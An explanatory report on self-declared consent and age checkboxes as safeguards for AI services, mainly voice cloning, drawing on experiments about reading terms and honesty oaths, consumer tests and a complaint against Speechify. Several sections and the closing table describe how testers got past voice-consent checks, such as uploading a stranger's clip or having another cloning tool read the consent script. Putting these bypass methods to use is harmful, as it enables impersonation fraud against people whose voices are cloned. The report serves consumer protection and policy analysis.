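# Attestation checkboxes as AI safety controls and why self-declared consent fails

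## What an attestation checkbox is and what it can tell a provider

An attestation gate is a step in an online service that opens a feature once the user declares something, without checking that the declaration is true. This self-declaration can be a ticked box, a typed birth date or an accepted policy. AI companies put these gates in front of features that can harm people, such as software that copies a voice from a minute of speech and chatbots unsuitable for young children. Other websites used them long before AI companies did. Alcohol sellers and pornography sites have visitors click a button to say they are adults, and almost all online accounts require users to agree to terms.

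An attestation checkbox costs the provider almost nothing, takes the user a second or two and requires no documents. But the provider must rely on the honesty of the people it has reason to worry about. A false statement often harms a third party, whose voice, image or safety is at stake and who may never see the box.

### Three common forms

A consent declaration is a user's statement that they have permission to use something belonging to another person. ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic speech, relies on one for its quicker cloning tool. According to ElevenLabs' *Instant Voice Cloning*, the user must upload or record a minute or two of audio, name the clone, "confirm that you have the right and consent to clone the voice", and click Save. If the voice is someone else's, that person takes no part in the process. The US non-profit Consumer Reports tried six voice-cloning products and found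 that four required only a ticked box or a similar statement, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025).

An age gate relies on the user's word about their age, given by typing a birth date, ticking a box or accepting terms that contain an age limit. The terms of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, require users to be "at least 18 years old or the minimum age required" for consent in their location, whichever is higher. SQ Magazine reported in June 2026 that the company also asks new users to confirm their age when they create an account.

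The third form is the acceptable-use click, where a user accepts the provider's list of forbidden uses, called a usage policy. Lawyers call a contract accepted this way a clickwrap. The wording tends to be general. *How to Clone a Voice*, a help page from another voice-cloning company, PlayHT, gives the last step in making an instant clone as "Read and Agree to the Terms of Use and Privacy Policy", so one click covers every rule in both documents.

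These declarations differ in what it would take to check them. A passport office or a bank already has a person's age on file. The speaker knows best whether they agreed to a voice clone, so a provider that wants to find out has to contact them. An acceptable-use click is a promise about future conduct, and no evidence available at sign-up can show whether the user will keep it.

### What providers use the gate for

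The most modest purpose of an attestation checkbox is to inform users. Someone making a birthday message in a friend's voice may never have thought about permission, and a sentence beside the box can remind them to get it first. This works only if they read the sentence, and experiments suggest that most users accept terms without reading them.

An attestation checkbox can also mislead the public. In July 2026, the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), addressed to US attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission, accused the voice company Speechify of deceiving consumers with a consent box and a name field that nobody verified. The complaint alleges that users could enter any name, including the name of the person whose voice they were copying. Its legal theory is that the box leads a reasonable consumer to believe a working safeguard is in place. Regulators or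 courts must decide whether Speechify is liable, but the concern applies to any consent step that goes unverified, because people who believe a company verifies consent have less reason to press for a real check.

A provider may also hope to deter misuse by reminding users that rules exist and that someone might enforce them. ElevenLabs pairs its declaration with a warning that it can trace all generated audio to the user responsible. The effect of such a warning depends on what the provider knows about the account. The Consumer Federation of America alleges that Speechify opened accounts with only an email address, and tracing audio to a throwaway address would not identify the user.

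The provider can also store the time of the click, the account and the wording, and use this record later to justify closing the account or to defend itself in court. The record can help the provider even when the declaration is false. For example, the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which restricts the collection of data from children under 13, binds a general-audience service only if it has "actual knowledge" that a user is a child. Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy* explains that the prevailing reading of that standard lets a company treat a ticked age box as true. A ten-year-old who claims to be 13 therefore gives the company much the same legal protection as a real 13-year-old.

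A safety control, however, must keep out the people the rule excludes while admitting the rest, which is what a bare declaration does worst.

### Why a declaration screens badly

A statement helps separate honest people from liars only if liars find it harder or riskier to make. Economists call a message "cheap talk" when sending it takes no effort or money and nobody can check it. A consent box is nearly pure cheap talk, because clicking it takes a second whether or not the speaker agreed.

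The provider learns little from the checkbox, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 people want to use a voice-cloning tool and 20 of them mean harm. If all 980 honest users tick the box and 98% of the harmful users do too (19.6 people on average), the share of harmful users falls from 2% of applicants to about 1.96% of those admitted (19.6 out of 999.6).

If the provider replaced the box with a check that stopped 90% of the harmful users and 5% of the honest ones, it would admit 2 harmful users and 931 honest ones. The harmful share would fall to about 0.21%, but the check would also turn away 49 honest users.

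| Invented example, 1,000 applicants | No gate | Checkbox | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful users admitted | 20 | 19.6 | 2 |
| Honest users admitted | 980 | 980 | 931 |
| Harmful share of those admitted | 2% | 1.96% | 0.21% |
| Miss rate (harmful users let through) | 100% | 98% | 10% |
| False alarm rate (honest users stopped) | 0% | 0% | 5% |

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, produces the same result and works for any gate. The odds that a user who passes is harmful equal the odds before the gate, here 20 to 980, multiplied by a factor. That factor is the chance that a harmful user passes divided by the chance that an honest user passes. For the checkbox it is 0.98 divided by 1, so the odds barely change. For the check it is 0.10 divided by 0.95, or about 0.105, which cuts the odds to roughly a tenth.

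The check stops 18 harmful users and 49 honest ones, so nearly three-quarters of the people it turns away are honest. This happens because few users are harmful, and it would happen with many checks that sound accurate. Compared with the checkbox, the check keeps out 17.6 more harmful users but also turns away 49 honest ones, so it is worth having only if letting in one harmful user does more than about 2.8 times the damage of refusing one honest user, before counting the cost of running it and the loss of privacy. That threshold seems easy to meet for a tool that can imitate a grandchild's voice on the telephone, but it may not be for one that adds captions to videos.

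Everything in the checkbox column depends on the assumption that 98% of harmful users lie. If the box put off half of them, the harmful share would fall to about 1%, a real gain for a control that costs so little. Whether it does so depends on incentives. In the standard economic account of deterrence, a user lies when

gain > chance of being caught × penalty.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a fraudster expects to make $2,000 from a cloned voice and would lose $50,000 if caught. With a 1% chance of being caught, the expected penalty is $500, so lying is profitable. It stops being profitable when the chance reaches 4%. If the only penalty is losing a free account that takes a minute to replace, even certain detection would not deter the fraudster.

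The tick by itself barely affects either side of the inequality, though it may raise the penalty a little, since a false written statement makes it harder to plead ignorance later. Traceable output, a verified identity or an active investigations team raises the chance of being caught, and a provider can have any of these without a checkbox. The inequality omits the discomfort some people feel about lying even when it is safe, which belongs on the right-hand side with the expected penalty. That discomfort may be enough to stop a user with a weak motive, such as a bored prankster, but it is unlikely to matter much to someone planning a fraud.

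Age gates have the same problem with users who are not malicious. A child can get access to a chatbot by typing an earlier birth year and risks, at most, losing the account. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues, 2026), an audit of five popular chatbots, describes self-attestation as prone to circumvention because children often lie about their age.

### Age assurance

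Age assurance is any method of establishing how old someone is. The simplest is self-declaration. Inference draws on behaviour, such as the subjects an account holder writes about or the videos they watch. Estimation uses a face, usually with software that judges a photograph or short video. Verification compares the person's claim with a document or record, such as a passport or a bank's customer file.

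The same word can refer to different methods in different sources. The international standard published in December 2025, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), classes the analysis of both behaviour and faces as estimation. It reserves the term "inference" for the use of verified facts that imply an age, such as holding a credit card that only adults can obtain. The standard includes self-asserted age as a possible component of a system, but not as one of the three recognised methods. Similarly, *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act*, from the British regulator Ofcom, lists self-declaration among the methods that Ofcom does not consider capable of being "highly effective". An age limit that exists only in a provider's terms belongs in the same group, according to *Age assurance Ofcom publishes guidance*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin.

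A document alone is weak evidence of a user's age, because a teenager can hold up a parent's licence. The ISO/IEC standard therefore requires "binding", a link between the age result and the right individual. A provider might establish this link by comparing the face on the document with the face at the camera. The standard also describes successive validation, in which a provider starts with a light check and moves to a stricter one if the first result is inconclusive. In the invented example, a provider that used successive validation could offer the 49 honest users another way to gain access.

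Not everyone can pass a document check. Transformer, citing a 2024 University of Maryland report, says that 2.6 million Americans have no government identification and 34.5 million have none that is up to date, disproportionately younger people and people of colour. A document check would therefore wrongly refuse people in these groups more often. Users who do have the papers must hand over a face scan or passport details, and a store of such data attracts thieves. These drawbacks help to explain why providers still use the checkbox. BSI, the British standards body, cites research by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, in which only two of 50 online services aimed at children systematically assured age when a user opened an account.

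### Verified consent and liveness checks

Verified consent is agreement that the provider gets from the affected person, with evidence that it came from them. For voices, the evidence is usually a recording of the person reading a set statement. OpenAI, which limits cloning from recordings to approved customers, requires the speaker to read a sentence that begins "I am the owner of this voice and I consent". The recording fails if the speaker departs from the script at all, and the voice in it must match the voice in the sample used for cloning. Microsoft also uses a recorded statement, both to record permission and to confirm that the person consenting is the speaker in the sample.

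The comparison of voices is the most important part of the check, because without it a user could read the statement aloud and then upload a recording of somebody else. Speechify has added such a comparison to the API that other companies use to access its software. Until September 2026 a developer could send a name and an email address as proof of consent, which Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* calls "an assertion". Now the speaker reads a single-use phrase aloud, and Speechify checks the recording against both the phrase and the voice to be cloned. Under Speechify's *Voice cloning consent*, "permission relayed by someone else does not pass", whereas a checkbox accepts it.

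According to ElevenLabs' *Clone your voice in every language, in minutes*, the company takes the user's word for an instant clone, but for its more realistic professional clones it requires a test called Voice Captcha to confirm that the uploaded audio matches the user's own voice.

Even when the words and voice match, the sound may come from a replayed recording. A liveness check tests whether a voice or face comes from a person who is present. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025), a design proposal from a company that hosts AI models, suggests that the software generate a new sentence for each session, so that no earlier recording can contain it, and accept sound only from a live microphone, not an uploaded file. According to the proposal, the design is not foolproof, because an impostor could produce the required sentence with a different voice-cloning program.

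A prompt to read something aloud offers no protection unless the provider checks the recording. When the Consumer Federation of America tested Speechify's consumer product, Speechify Studio, the software displayed a script for the speaker to read and then, the complaint alleges, accepted a pre-recorded clip of different words. If so, the script was another attestation gate, because the software did not check whether the speaker had read it.

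Even a valid recording of consent has a limited scope. A speaker who reads the sentence OpenAI prescribes agrees to the creation of a synthetic voice model, but not to anything specific the voice will later say.

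## Experiments on reading terms and promising honesty

The value of an attestation gate depends on whether users read what they accept and whether making a promise changes their behavior. Researchers have tested both on students, shoppers and paid survey participants.

### Do people read what they accept?

*The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2016) reports the best-known experiment, in which 543 people joined a fictitious social network called "NameDrop". Of these, 74% skipped the privacy policy by choosing a "quick join" option. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on the policy, which an adult would need about half an hour to read. Everyone saw the terms of service, which should have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. At the reading speeds the researchers assumed, that is enough time to read at most 240 of the more than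 4,000 words.

The terms allowed NameDrop to share users' data with their employers and the US National Security Agency, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Of the participants, 98% missed these clauses and 93% agreed to the terms. Those who declined spent 90 seconds longer on the terms than those who accepted.

PCWorld reported that the participants were undergraduates from one large communication class and that the researchers told them their university was working with NameDrop, which may have made them less careful. But older people behaved much the same way in a follow-up by the same researchers, published in 2022 and described in Public Citizen's *Study finds 83% of consumers agreed to social network terms of service*. According to YFile, York University's news site, 77.6% of the 500 participants, all aged 50 and over, accepted the privacy policy through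 the clickwrap, and 83.4% accepted terms that demanded a kidney or another body part in exchange for the service.

People in an experiment have little at stake, and some may have assumed that no company would enforce a clause demanding a kidney. Real shoppers read even less. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read at most a small part of it.

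The study tested a theory that lawyers and economists often use to argue against regulating standard contracts. According to a 2009 draft by Bakos and colleagues, the theory is that a minority of careful buyers can discipline sellers, because sellers who want their business must offer everyone fair terms. One or two readers in 1,000 is a very small minority. Even if more customers read the terms, careful customers would be a weak safeguard in voice cloning, because the person affected is often not a customer and has no purchase to withhold.

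Marotta-Wurgler, in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, used browsing records to compare software sellers and found that displaying the licence more prominently had little effect on how many shoppers read it. Those who did read it were just as likely to buy when the terms were one-sided. An AI company that moves its usage policy from the bottom of its website to the sign-up page should therefore not expect many more readers.

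All of these studies concern documents that run to thousands of words. They are strong evidence that a provider cannot assume users who click to accept an acceptable-use policy know what it forbids, even if the policy legally binds them. They are much weaker evidence about a consent declaration like the one ElevenLabs uses, which is about a dozen words long. Users may skip that too, out of habit, but these studies did not test it.

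### The signing-first finding and its retraction

For much of the 2010s, researchers and governments believed that a declaration could make people considerably more honest if made at the right moment. In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman published three studies of forms that people had a reason to lie on. They reported that people told the truth more often if they signed a statement of honesty at the top of the form, before filling it in, than if they signed at the bottom. They argued that signing first brought ethics to mind before the temptation to lie arose.

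The reported effects were large. In one laboratory experiment, 101 people received a dollar for each puzzle they claimed to have solved, and signing at the top cut the share who exaggerated from 79% to 37%. In a field study, 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported their mileage on a form and signed a promise that the information was true, at either the top or the bottom. Those who signed at the top reported driving about 10% more, which looked like honesty because low mileage tends to make insurance cheaper.

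*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reported six studies, with 5,794 participants in total, that failed to reproduce the effect. Three of the researchers had set out to extend the original finding but found no effect in five experiments. They then invited all five original authors to join them in repeating the puzzle experiment with 1,235 people, about twelve times the original number. Signing first made no difference to how many people cheated, how much they cheated or what expenses they claimed. By then, other researchers had cited the 2012 paper 345 times, and governments around the world had tried to apply its finding.

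Kristal and colleagues also published the data from the 2012 field study and pointed out that the two groups of customers differed by about 15,000 miles in their odometer readings before the experiment began, although the insurer had supposedly assigned them at random. A group of anonymous researchers downloaded the file and found much worse problems, which they described in August 2021 with the researchers who run Data Colada, a blog about the reliability of behavioural research. As many customers appeared to have driven 40,000 miles as 1,000, and none had driven more than 50,000. Thousands of people had supposedly written down their mileage by hand without favouring round numbers. Half of the starting mileages for customers' first cars were in a different font from the rest, and they were near-copies of the other half with a small random number added.

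Data Colada concluded that someone had fabricated the data but that the file could not show who. The journal retracted the paper. Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson, who write the blog, later reported in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (2023) that someone had also tampered with the puzzle experiment by moving participants' results from one group to another. They identified Gino as the only author involved in collecting and analysing that data. Gino denies the allegations and sued Harvard, her employer, which revoked her tenure in 2025. Chavez (2026) reports in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial* that a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight of her claims in November 2026 without deciding whether she had committed misconduct. Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026) report in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider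 Ruling* that she has asked the judge to reconsider the ruling on one claim.

The retraction removes what had looked like the best evidence that a simple declaration could greatly reduce lying, but it does not show that declarations are useless. The failed replications mainly compared signing at the top of a form with signing at the bottom. Kristal and colleagues wrote that they had too little evidence to say whether signing is better than not signing at all, which is what a provider needs to know when deciding whether to have a checkbox.

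### The honesty-oath experiment

The largest test comparing declarations with no declaration is *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, Nature Human Behaviour, 2024). The researchers recruited 21,506 people in the UK and the US through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. A control group of 953 took no oath, and everyone else took one of 21 honesty oaths. A preprint, *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (2024), gives the wording and results for each oath.

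Participants earned money by sorting numbers into odd and even, with a penny for every second they had left on the clock. They then reported their earnings. The researchers deducted a 35% tax on the reported figure and gave it to the Red Cross, so that

payment = actual earnings − 0.35 × reported earnings.

Someone who earned £1 kept 65p after an honest report and the whole pound after reporting no earnings. Average earnings were 49p, so a typical participant could gain about 17p by lying. The researchers knew what everyone had earned but punished nobody. The expected penalty in the previous section's deterrence inequality was therefore zero, and an oath could work only by making people less comfortable about lying.

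Participants without an oath reported 82.3% of their earnings on average, and those with one reported 86.2%. Ten of the 21 oaths made a statistically significant difference, raising the reported share by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points in the researchers' statistical model, whose estimates differ slightly from the raw averages. Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size, is the gap between two group averages divided by the spread of individual results. Researchers usually call 0.2 small. The d was 0.09 for the oaths as a whole and 0.20 for the most effective one.

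| What the oath added to a plain promise of honesty | Average share of earnings reported | Same, for those who ticked a box | Participants who under-reported | Participants who reported nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oath | 82.3% | n/a | 31.3% | 9.4% |
| Nothing (plain promise only) | 85.0% | 84.8% | 27.5% | 8.4% |
| Named the act: reporting income from the task | 89.7% | 86.9% | 18.5% | 4.8% |
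| Misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 88.3% | 21.5% | 4.8% |
| Dishonesty takes money from the Red Cross | 88.5% | 88.5% | 22.2% | 5.3% |
| Most people think honesty is right | 87.0% | 88.5% | 24.3% | 6.4% |
| Honesty earns fellow citizens' trust | 82.7% | 82.7% | 28.8% | 9.5% |

The plain promise, "I hereby declare that I will provide honest information in this study", had no statistically significant effect. The most effective oath differed only in its ending, which named the report the participant was about to make. With that oath, 18.5% of people under-reported, compared with 31.3% with no oath. Oaths that stated the rule or explained what counted as dishonest also worked well, while appeals to trust, empathy and good character had little effect.

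A plausible explanation is that people cheat as long as they can still think of themselves as honest, and a precise statement leaves them fewer excuses. Shaul Shalvi, a behavioural economist not involved in the study, told Scientific American that "subtle hints are not sufficient" (*Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior*). The ranking of the oaths is less certain than the table suggests, because after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the 20 more elaborate oaths was significantly better than the plain one.

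The researchers also had half the people take the oath by ticking a box and half by retyping the text, which on average made no significant difference. But with the most effective oath, people who retyped it reported 92.4% of their earnings, and people who ticked the box reported 86.9%. A provider that wants to keep its checkbox might therefore do better with a sentence saying that the act is forbidden, which worked nearly as well when ticked. Each of these figures comes from only about 500 people, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

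The timing of the oath had a small effect. Participants who took it just before reporting their income declared 87.4% of it, and those who took it a few minutes earlier, before the sorting task, declared 85.0%. Users of AI services often accept a usage policy months before they do anything it forbids, and the experiment is not evidence that a promise lasts that long.

Ariely and Mazar, two of the retracted paper's authors, were among the many collaborators on the oath experiment. Zickfeld ran the study and analysed the data. The team registered its plans in advance and published its datasets, so other researchers can check the results.

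Other research points to a small effect. Zickfeld and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 124 earlier results that found a d of 0.27, which fell to as little as 0.14 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive findings. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* found a d of 0.13 in a separate series of experiments, although in one of them the oath made people less honest. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, the share of dishonest messages in a game fell from 56% to 41% when players could sign an oath, a result of borderline statistical significance. The oath did more to prevent lies that cost the other player money than lies that benefited both. That is mildly encouraging for consent boxes, since a false claim of consent harms someone else.

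### Careless and determined users

None of these experiments involved an AI service, so applying their results to AI consent boxes is an inference. How far it holds depends on the user. A careless user breaks a rule because they have not thought about it or can tell themselves it does not quite apply to them. A determined user knows the rule, expects to gain from breaking it and needs no excuse. Someone who clones a friend's voice for a birthday message is usually careless, while someone who clones a stranger's voice to ask the stranger's grandmother for money is determined. Children who enter a false birth date do not quite fit either description, because they mean no harm but know the date is false.

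The people in the oath experiment were much closer to the careless kind. Most were honest without any oath, and the rest were lying for very small sums. The results can still give a rough idea of the best a declaration might achieve. With no oath, 31.3% of people under-reported, compared with 27.5% after the plain promise and 18.5% after the best oath. If the oaths worked by making would-be liars honest, about 88% of the would-be liars still lied after the plain promise, and about 59% after the best oath.

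These percentages can be compared with a gate's miss rate. In the previous section's invented example, 20 of 1,000 applicants mean harm and an ordinary checkbox admits 19.6 of them. A gate as effective as the plain promise would admit about 18, and one as effective as the best oath about 12. Stopping 8 of 20 harmful users with one sentence would be an excellent result, but it would require them to respond like people who stood to gain 17p. The fraudster in that example expected to make $2,000, thousands of times as much.

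There are other reasons to expect a real consent box to work less well than the oaths in the experiment. Participants could decline the oath and carry on, and about 2% did. Zickfeld and colleagues describe voluntary commitment as important to successful oaths, but a user who does not tick a consent box cannot use the feature, so ticking it may feel more like a requirement than a promise. The experiment also did not compare the oaths with the same words shown as a notice. If the oaths worked mainly because of the information in them, a provider could display the rule beside the upload button without a checkbox, though it would lose the record of the click.

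The evidence supports some simple improvements to checkboxes for careless users. In the Max Planck Society's *Oath against tax evasion*, Isabel Thielmann, one of the researchers, contrasts a promise to report one's income correctly with a general statement such as "I hereby accept the principles of ethical conduct". By that standard, "I agree to the Terms of Use" is about the weakest wording a voice-cloning company could choose. Better wording would be "I asked the person whose voice this is, and they agreed to let me clone it. Cloning a voice without permission is forbidden." This names the act and states the rule, and a user who had assumed that a friend would not mind would have to notice that they never asked. IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) recommends placing such a statement directly before the act, which here means beside the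 button that creates the clone rather than on the sign-up page.

Providers should test their wording, because even specialists are poor at guessing which wording will work. Zickfeld and colleagues asked behavioural scientists, finance workers and members of the public to predict the results, and no group picked the most effective oath. A voice-cloning company could show users different sentences at random, then ask a sample of those who ticked each one for a recording from the speaker. That would measure how often each declaration was false, which counting ticks does not.

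Better wording would do little to stop determined users, because precise wording works by removing excuses, and people planning fraud don't rely on excuses.

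## Voice cloning services that ask users to tick a consent box

Voice cloning attracts determined users as well as careless ones, because a copy of a relative's voice makes a fraudster more convincing. In the "grandparent scam", a caller pretends to be a young relative who has crashed a car or been jailed and needs money immediately. Consumer Reports asked Americans about such calls in February 2024. Brookman (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, quotes a member from Massachusetts who fell for a caller who sounded very much like a nephew, despite having worked in law enforcement and intelligence for more than 60 years.

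Nobody has good figures on how many of these calls use a cloned voice. Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impersonation scams of all kinds in 2025, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2026). The Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026) gives an FBI figure of $893 million for AI-related scams that year. Neither figure is specific to cloned voices. NBC Miami points out that grandparent scams predate voice cloning, and a frightened grandparent may well mistake an ordinary impostor for the real grandchild.

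### The Consumer Reports test

Consumer Reports published its test of six voice-cloning services in March 2025. It picked free or cheap products with varying safeguards. Researchers took publicly available audio of a colleague and tried to clone the voice on each service, as a stranger could do with a video from social media. Brookman, the organisation's head of technology policy, told a Senate subcommittee that the researchers easily succeeded on the four services that required only a declaration. The prices below come from NBC Miami.

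| Service | Step before cloning | Price of a clone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Declaration | $5 | Easily cloned |
| Speechify | Declaration | Free | Easily cloned |
| PlayHT | Declaration | Free | Easily cloned |
| Lovo | Declaration | Free | Easily cloned |
| Resemble AI | Audio recorded in real time | $1 | Cloned by playing a recording, but with a poor result |
| Descript | Recorded consent statement | Free | Not easily cloned, though another cloning tool could fake the statement |

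Resemble AI did not let new users upload a file for their first clone, so the researchers played the colleague's voice from a computer while the service was recording. IT Brew reports that they did not find the resulting clone "compelling". The loudspeaker may have degraded the sound, in which case someone with better equipment might have succeeded. Descript's requirement was harder to get around because it asked for particular words that were unlikely to appear in any existing recording of the colleague.

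Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* said that four companies had failed to take basic steps, while NBC said that five had safeguards that were easy to bypass. The difference is Resemble AI, and it depends on whether a poor clone counts as a success.

The researchers also found that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript opened accounts for anyone who gave a name, an email address or both. Descript had the best consent check of the six companies, but it would therefore have struggled to identify a user who got past it.

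This was a small test, and Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that it relied partly on the companies' own reports about themselves and that some did not reply. It is good evidence that a false declaration would have worked on four popular services, but it does not measure how many of their users make false declarations.

### The Proof News test

The news outlet Proof News had run a similar test in June 2024 and reached similar conclusions. Its article *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone's Voice Without Consent* covers eight tools: five that Consumer Reports later tested (all but Resemble AI), plus Veed, VoCloner and Respeecher.

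According to the article, Lovo required users to declare that they had "the required rights or permissions" to upload and copy the recordings. PlayHT's box referred to "all the necessary rights or consents to clone and use this voice", and ElevenLabs used nearly the same phrase. In the honesty-oath experiment, naming the specific act worked best. These declarations are vaguer, and none requires users to say whether they have spoken to the person. A careless user who found a clip on YouTube could decide that a public video gives them the "rights" and tick the box without feeling dishonest.

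Lovo's terms of service went further and required written consent from every identifiable person whose voice a user cloned. Lovo also gave users a form for the speaker's contact details, which it could have used to ask the speaker directly, but the form was optional.

Descript and Veed made users read a script aloud and checked the words with transcription software. The reporters got past both checks by having a different cloning tool read the script into the microphone. They found this especially easy with PlayHT, whose free version placed few limits on what a clone could say. Consumer Reports described the same weakness in Descript nine months later.

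Only Respeecher, which sells to film and game studios, appeared to verify permission. Customers had to say whose voice they wanted to clone and why, and the company required a signed agreement. It warned that the process might be costly, which a studio hiring an actor can afford but someone making a birthday message probably can't.

### The complaint against Speechify

The Consumer Federation of America and students at UCLA's law school described one service, Speechify, in more detail in a July 2026 complaint. They opened free and paid accounts and cloned the voices of a private individual and of a public figure who had not licensed his voice.

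To clone a voice in Speechify Studio, a user supplied 5 to 60 seconds of audio. Users who recorded it in the browser saw a script to read aloud, but according to the Consumer Federation of America, the software accepted a recording of different words and did not check that a live person was speaking. Users could also avoid the script by uploading a file, so the only remaining safeguards were the consent box and the name field.

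According to the complaint, users also had to affirm in the declaration that they were not submitting the voice of a celebrity or political figure. The testers cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech.

They then had cloned and ready-made voices read messages modelled on known scams. In one, a caller demanded $1.45 to release a parcel. In others, a boss needed five $100 gift cards, a tax official threatened criminal charges, and a weeping grandchild asked for $5,000 in bail. According to the complaint, Speechify Studio read the scam scripts in a "breathless, panicked voice" and raised no warning. The testers also had the Biden clone repeat the message of a January 2024 robocall. A political consultant and a magician had used ElevenLabs to imitate Biden in that call and discourage people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. The consultant later faced criminal charges and a $6 million fine.

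Speechify's marketing may have weakened whatever effect the box had on careless users. Its website said people could "clone anyone's voice in seconds" and suggested sampling the voice of a loved one. Thomas Claburn reported in The Register that Speechify had suggested prank calls as a use for its tools and that PlayHT had also listed pranks. A user who has just read such a suggestion is less likely to take a consent statement seriously.

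The complaint is an advocacy document, and Speechify may dispute its account. But its main finding agrees with what Consumer Reports found 16 months earlier, and anyone with an account could have repeated the test. Speechify has since tightened its developer API, which began requiring verified consent from the speaker in September 2026. The complaint, however, concerned Speechify Studio, which the company aims at creators and businesses, and its regular text-to-speech service.

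### Unfair and deceptive practices

The complaint relies mainly on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. Most of its arguments would also apply under similar state laws.

A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

1. It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
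3. Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The complaint cites fraud and damaged reputations for the first condition. For the second, it argues that people whose voices are cloned have no dealings with Speechify and no way to stop the cloning. For the third, it says that better checks, such as live confirmation from the speaker, are feasible and affordable. Speechify's new rule for developers supports this claim by suggesting that the company could build such a check.

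Brookman cites the FTC's case against Qchex as a precedent. Qchex was an online service that let customers create cheques on any bank account number without adequately checking that they controlled the account. In 2009 a court ordered the operation to stop permanently. Qchex's failure to prevent a foreseeable misuse was unfair, even though it did not write the fraudulent cheques. A voice-cloning service that lets customers use any voice is in a similar position, although a cheque drawn on a stranger's account takes money more directly than a cloned voice does.

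The law does not make a company responsible for every misuse. Brookman explains that the FTC intervenes only when a company fails to take cost-effective measures that would have prevented a greater risk of injury. The invented example of 1,000 applicants involves much the same comparison of cost and risk.

Brookman says in his testimony that voice cloning has many legitimate uses, and lists audio editing, film dubbing and narration. He later says that voice-impersonation tools have "limited positive use cases", which would make the balance easy to strike. His conclusion can still hold despite this inconsistency, because lawmakers have to weigh the benefit of cloning without a consent check, and most narrators and editors who clone their own voices could read a sentence aloud first.

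Voice cloning can restore speech to people who have lost it, but they cannot record a consent statement. A company that required a recording from everyone would exclude some of the people who benefit most, so it would need another way for them to consent, such as a signed document reviewed by staff.

Under the separate test for deception, a practice is deceptive if a statement, omission or other conduct is likely to mislead consumers who interpret it reasonably, and if it is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. A company can deceive people this way without writing a false sentence. The complaint argues that Speechify did so by asking users to read a script, which it calls "a mechanism designed to appear protective while providing no actual protection". A reasonable person would assume that the software was checking for those words, much as a website checks the letters typed into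 a CAPTCHA.

That argument is stronger for the script than for the checkbox. Many people who tick "I confirm that I have the right to clone this voice" would understand that the company is taking their word for it. A request to read a particular text makes little sense unless the recording is checked.

Materiality may be harder to prove because the people who see the script are Speechify's customers, who may not care whether it works. According to the complaint, customers would trust the service less if they knew it didn't. But the people with the most reason to care are those whose voices someone might copy, and most of them never see the script.

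The deception claim alone could also leave people unprotected, because Speechify could satisfy it by removing the script and checking nothing. The unfairness claim avoids this problem because it concerns the lack of protection, not the impression users form.

Even a successful FTC case might cost a company little. Brookman told the Senate that the FTC cannot obtain penalties for most violations of Section 5, and that a 2021 Supreme Court decision often prevents it from recovering consumers' money. The complaint therefore also asks state attorneys general to act, and adds arguments under the laws of Tennessee, Pennsylvania and Washington. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, for example, makes people liable if they make someone's voice available to the public knowing that the person has not authorised it. A company might answer that it believed its users' declarations, but according to the complaint, Speechify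 knew or should have known better, at least after the Consumer Reports test. The complaint also argues that Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post, does not cover speech that a company's own software generates.

Claburn reported in March 2025 that the FTC had banned impersonating governments and businesses and had proposed to ban impersonating individuals too, but seemed to have made no further progress on the proposal. Consumer Reports' *Petition to the FTC and state Attorneys General* (2025) asked the FTC to finish extending the ban to cover individuals, and its *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* describes the delivery of the signatures.

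### What stronger checks stop and miss

Suppose someone wants to clone a stranger's voice from a one-minute clip in a social media video. The table shows which methods would get past different consent checks. Testers have tried every method except reading the consent statement in one's own voice, and the results for that method follow from how the checks work.

| Method | Tick box | Live recording | Set statement | Set statement matched to the sample |
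|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the clip | Works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Play the clip into the microphone | Not needed | Works, perhaps badly | Fails | Fails |
| Read the statement in one's own voice, then upload the clip | Not needed | Not needed | Works if the service takes the sample separately | Fails |
| Have another cloning tool read the statement in the stranger's voice | Not needed | Not needed | Works | Works |

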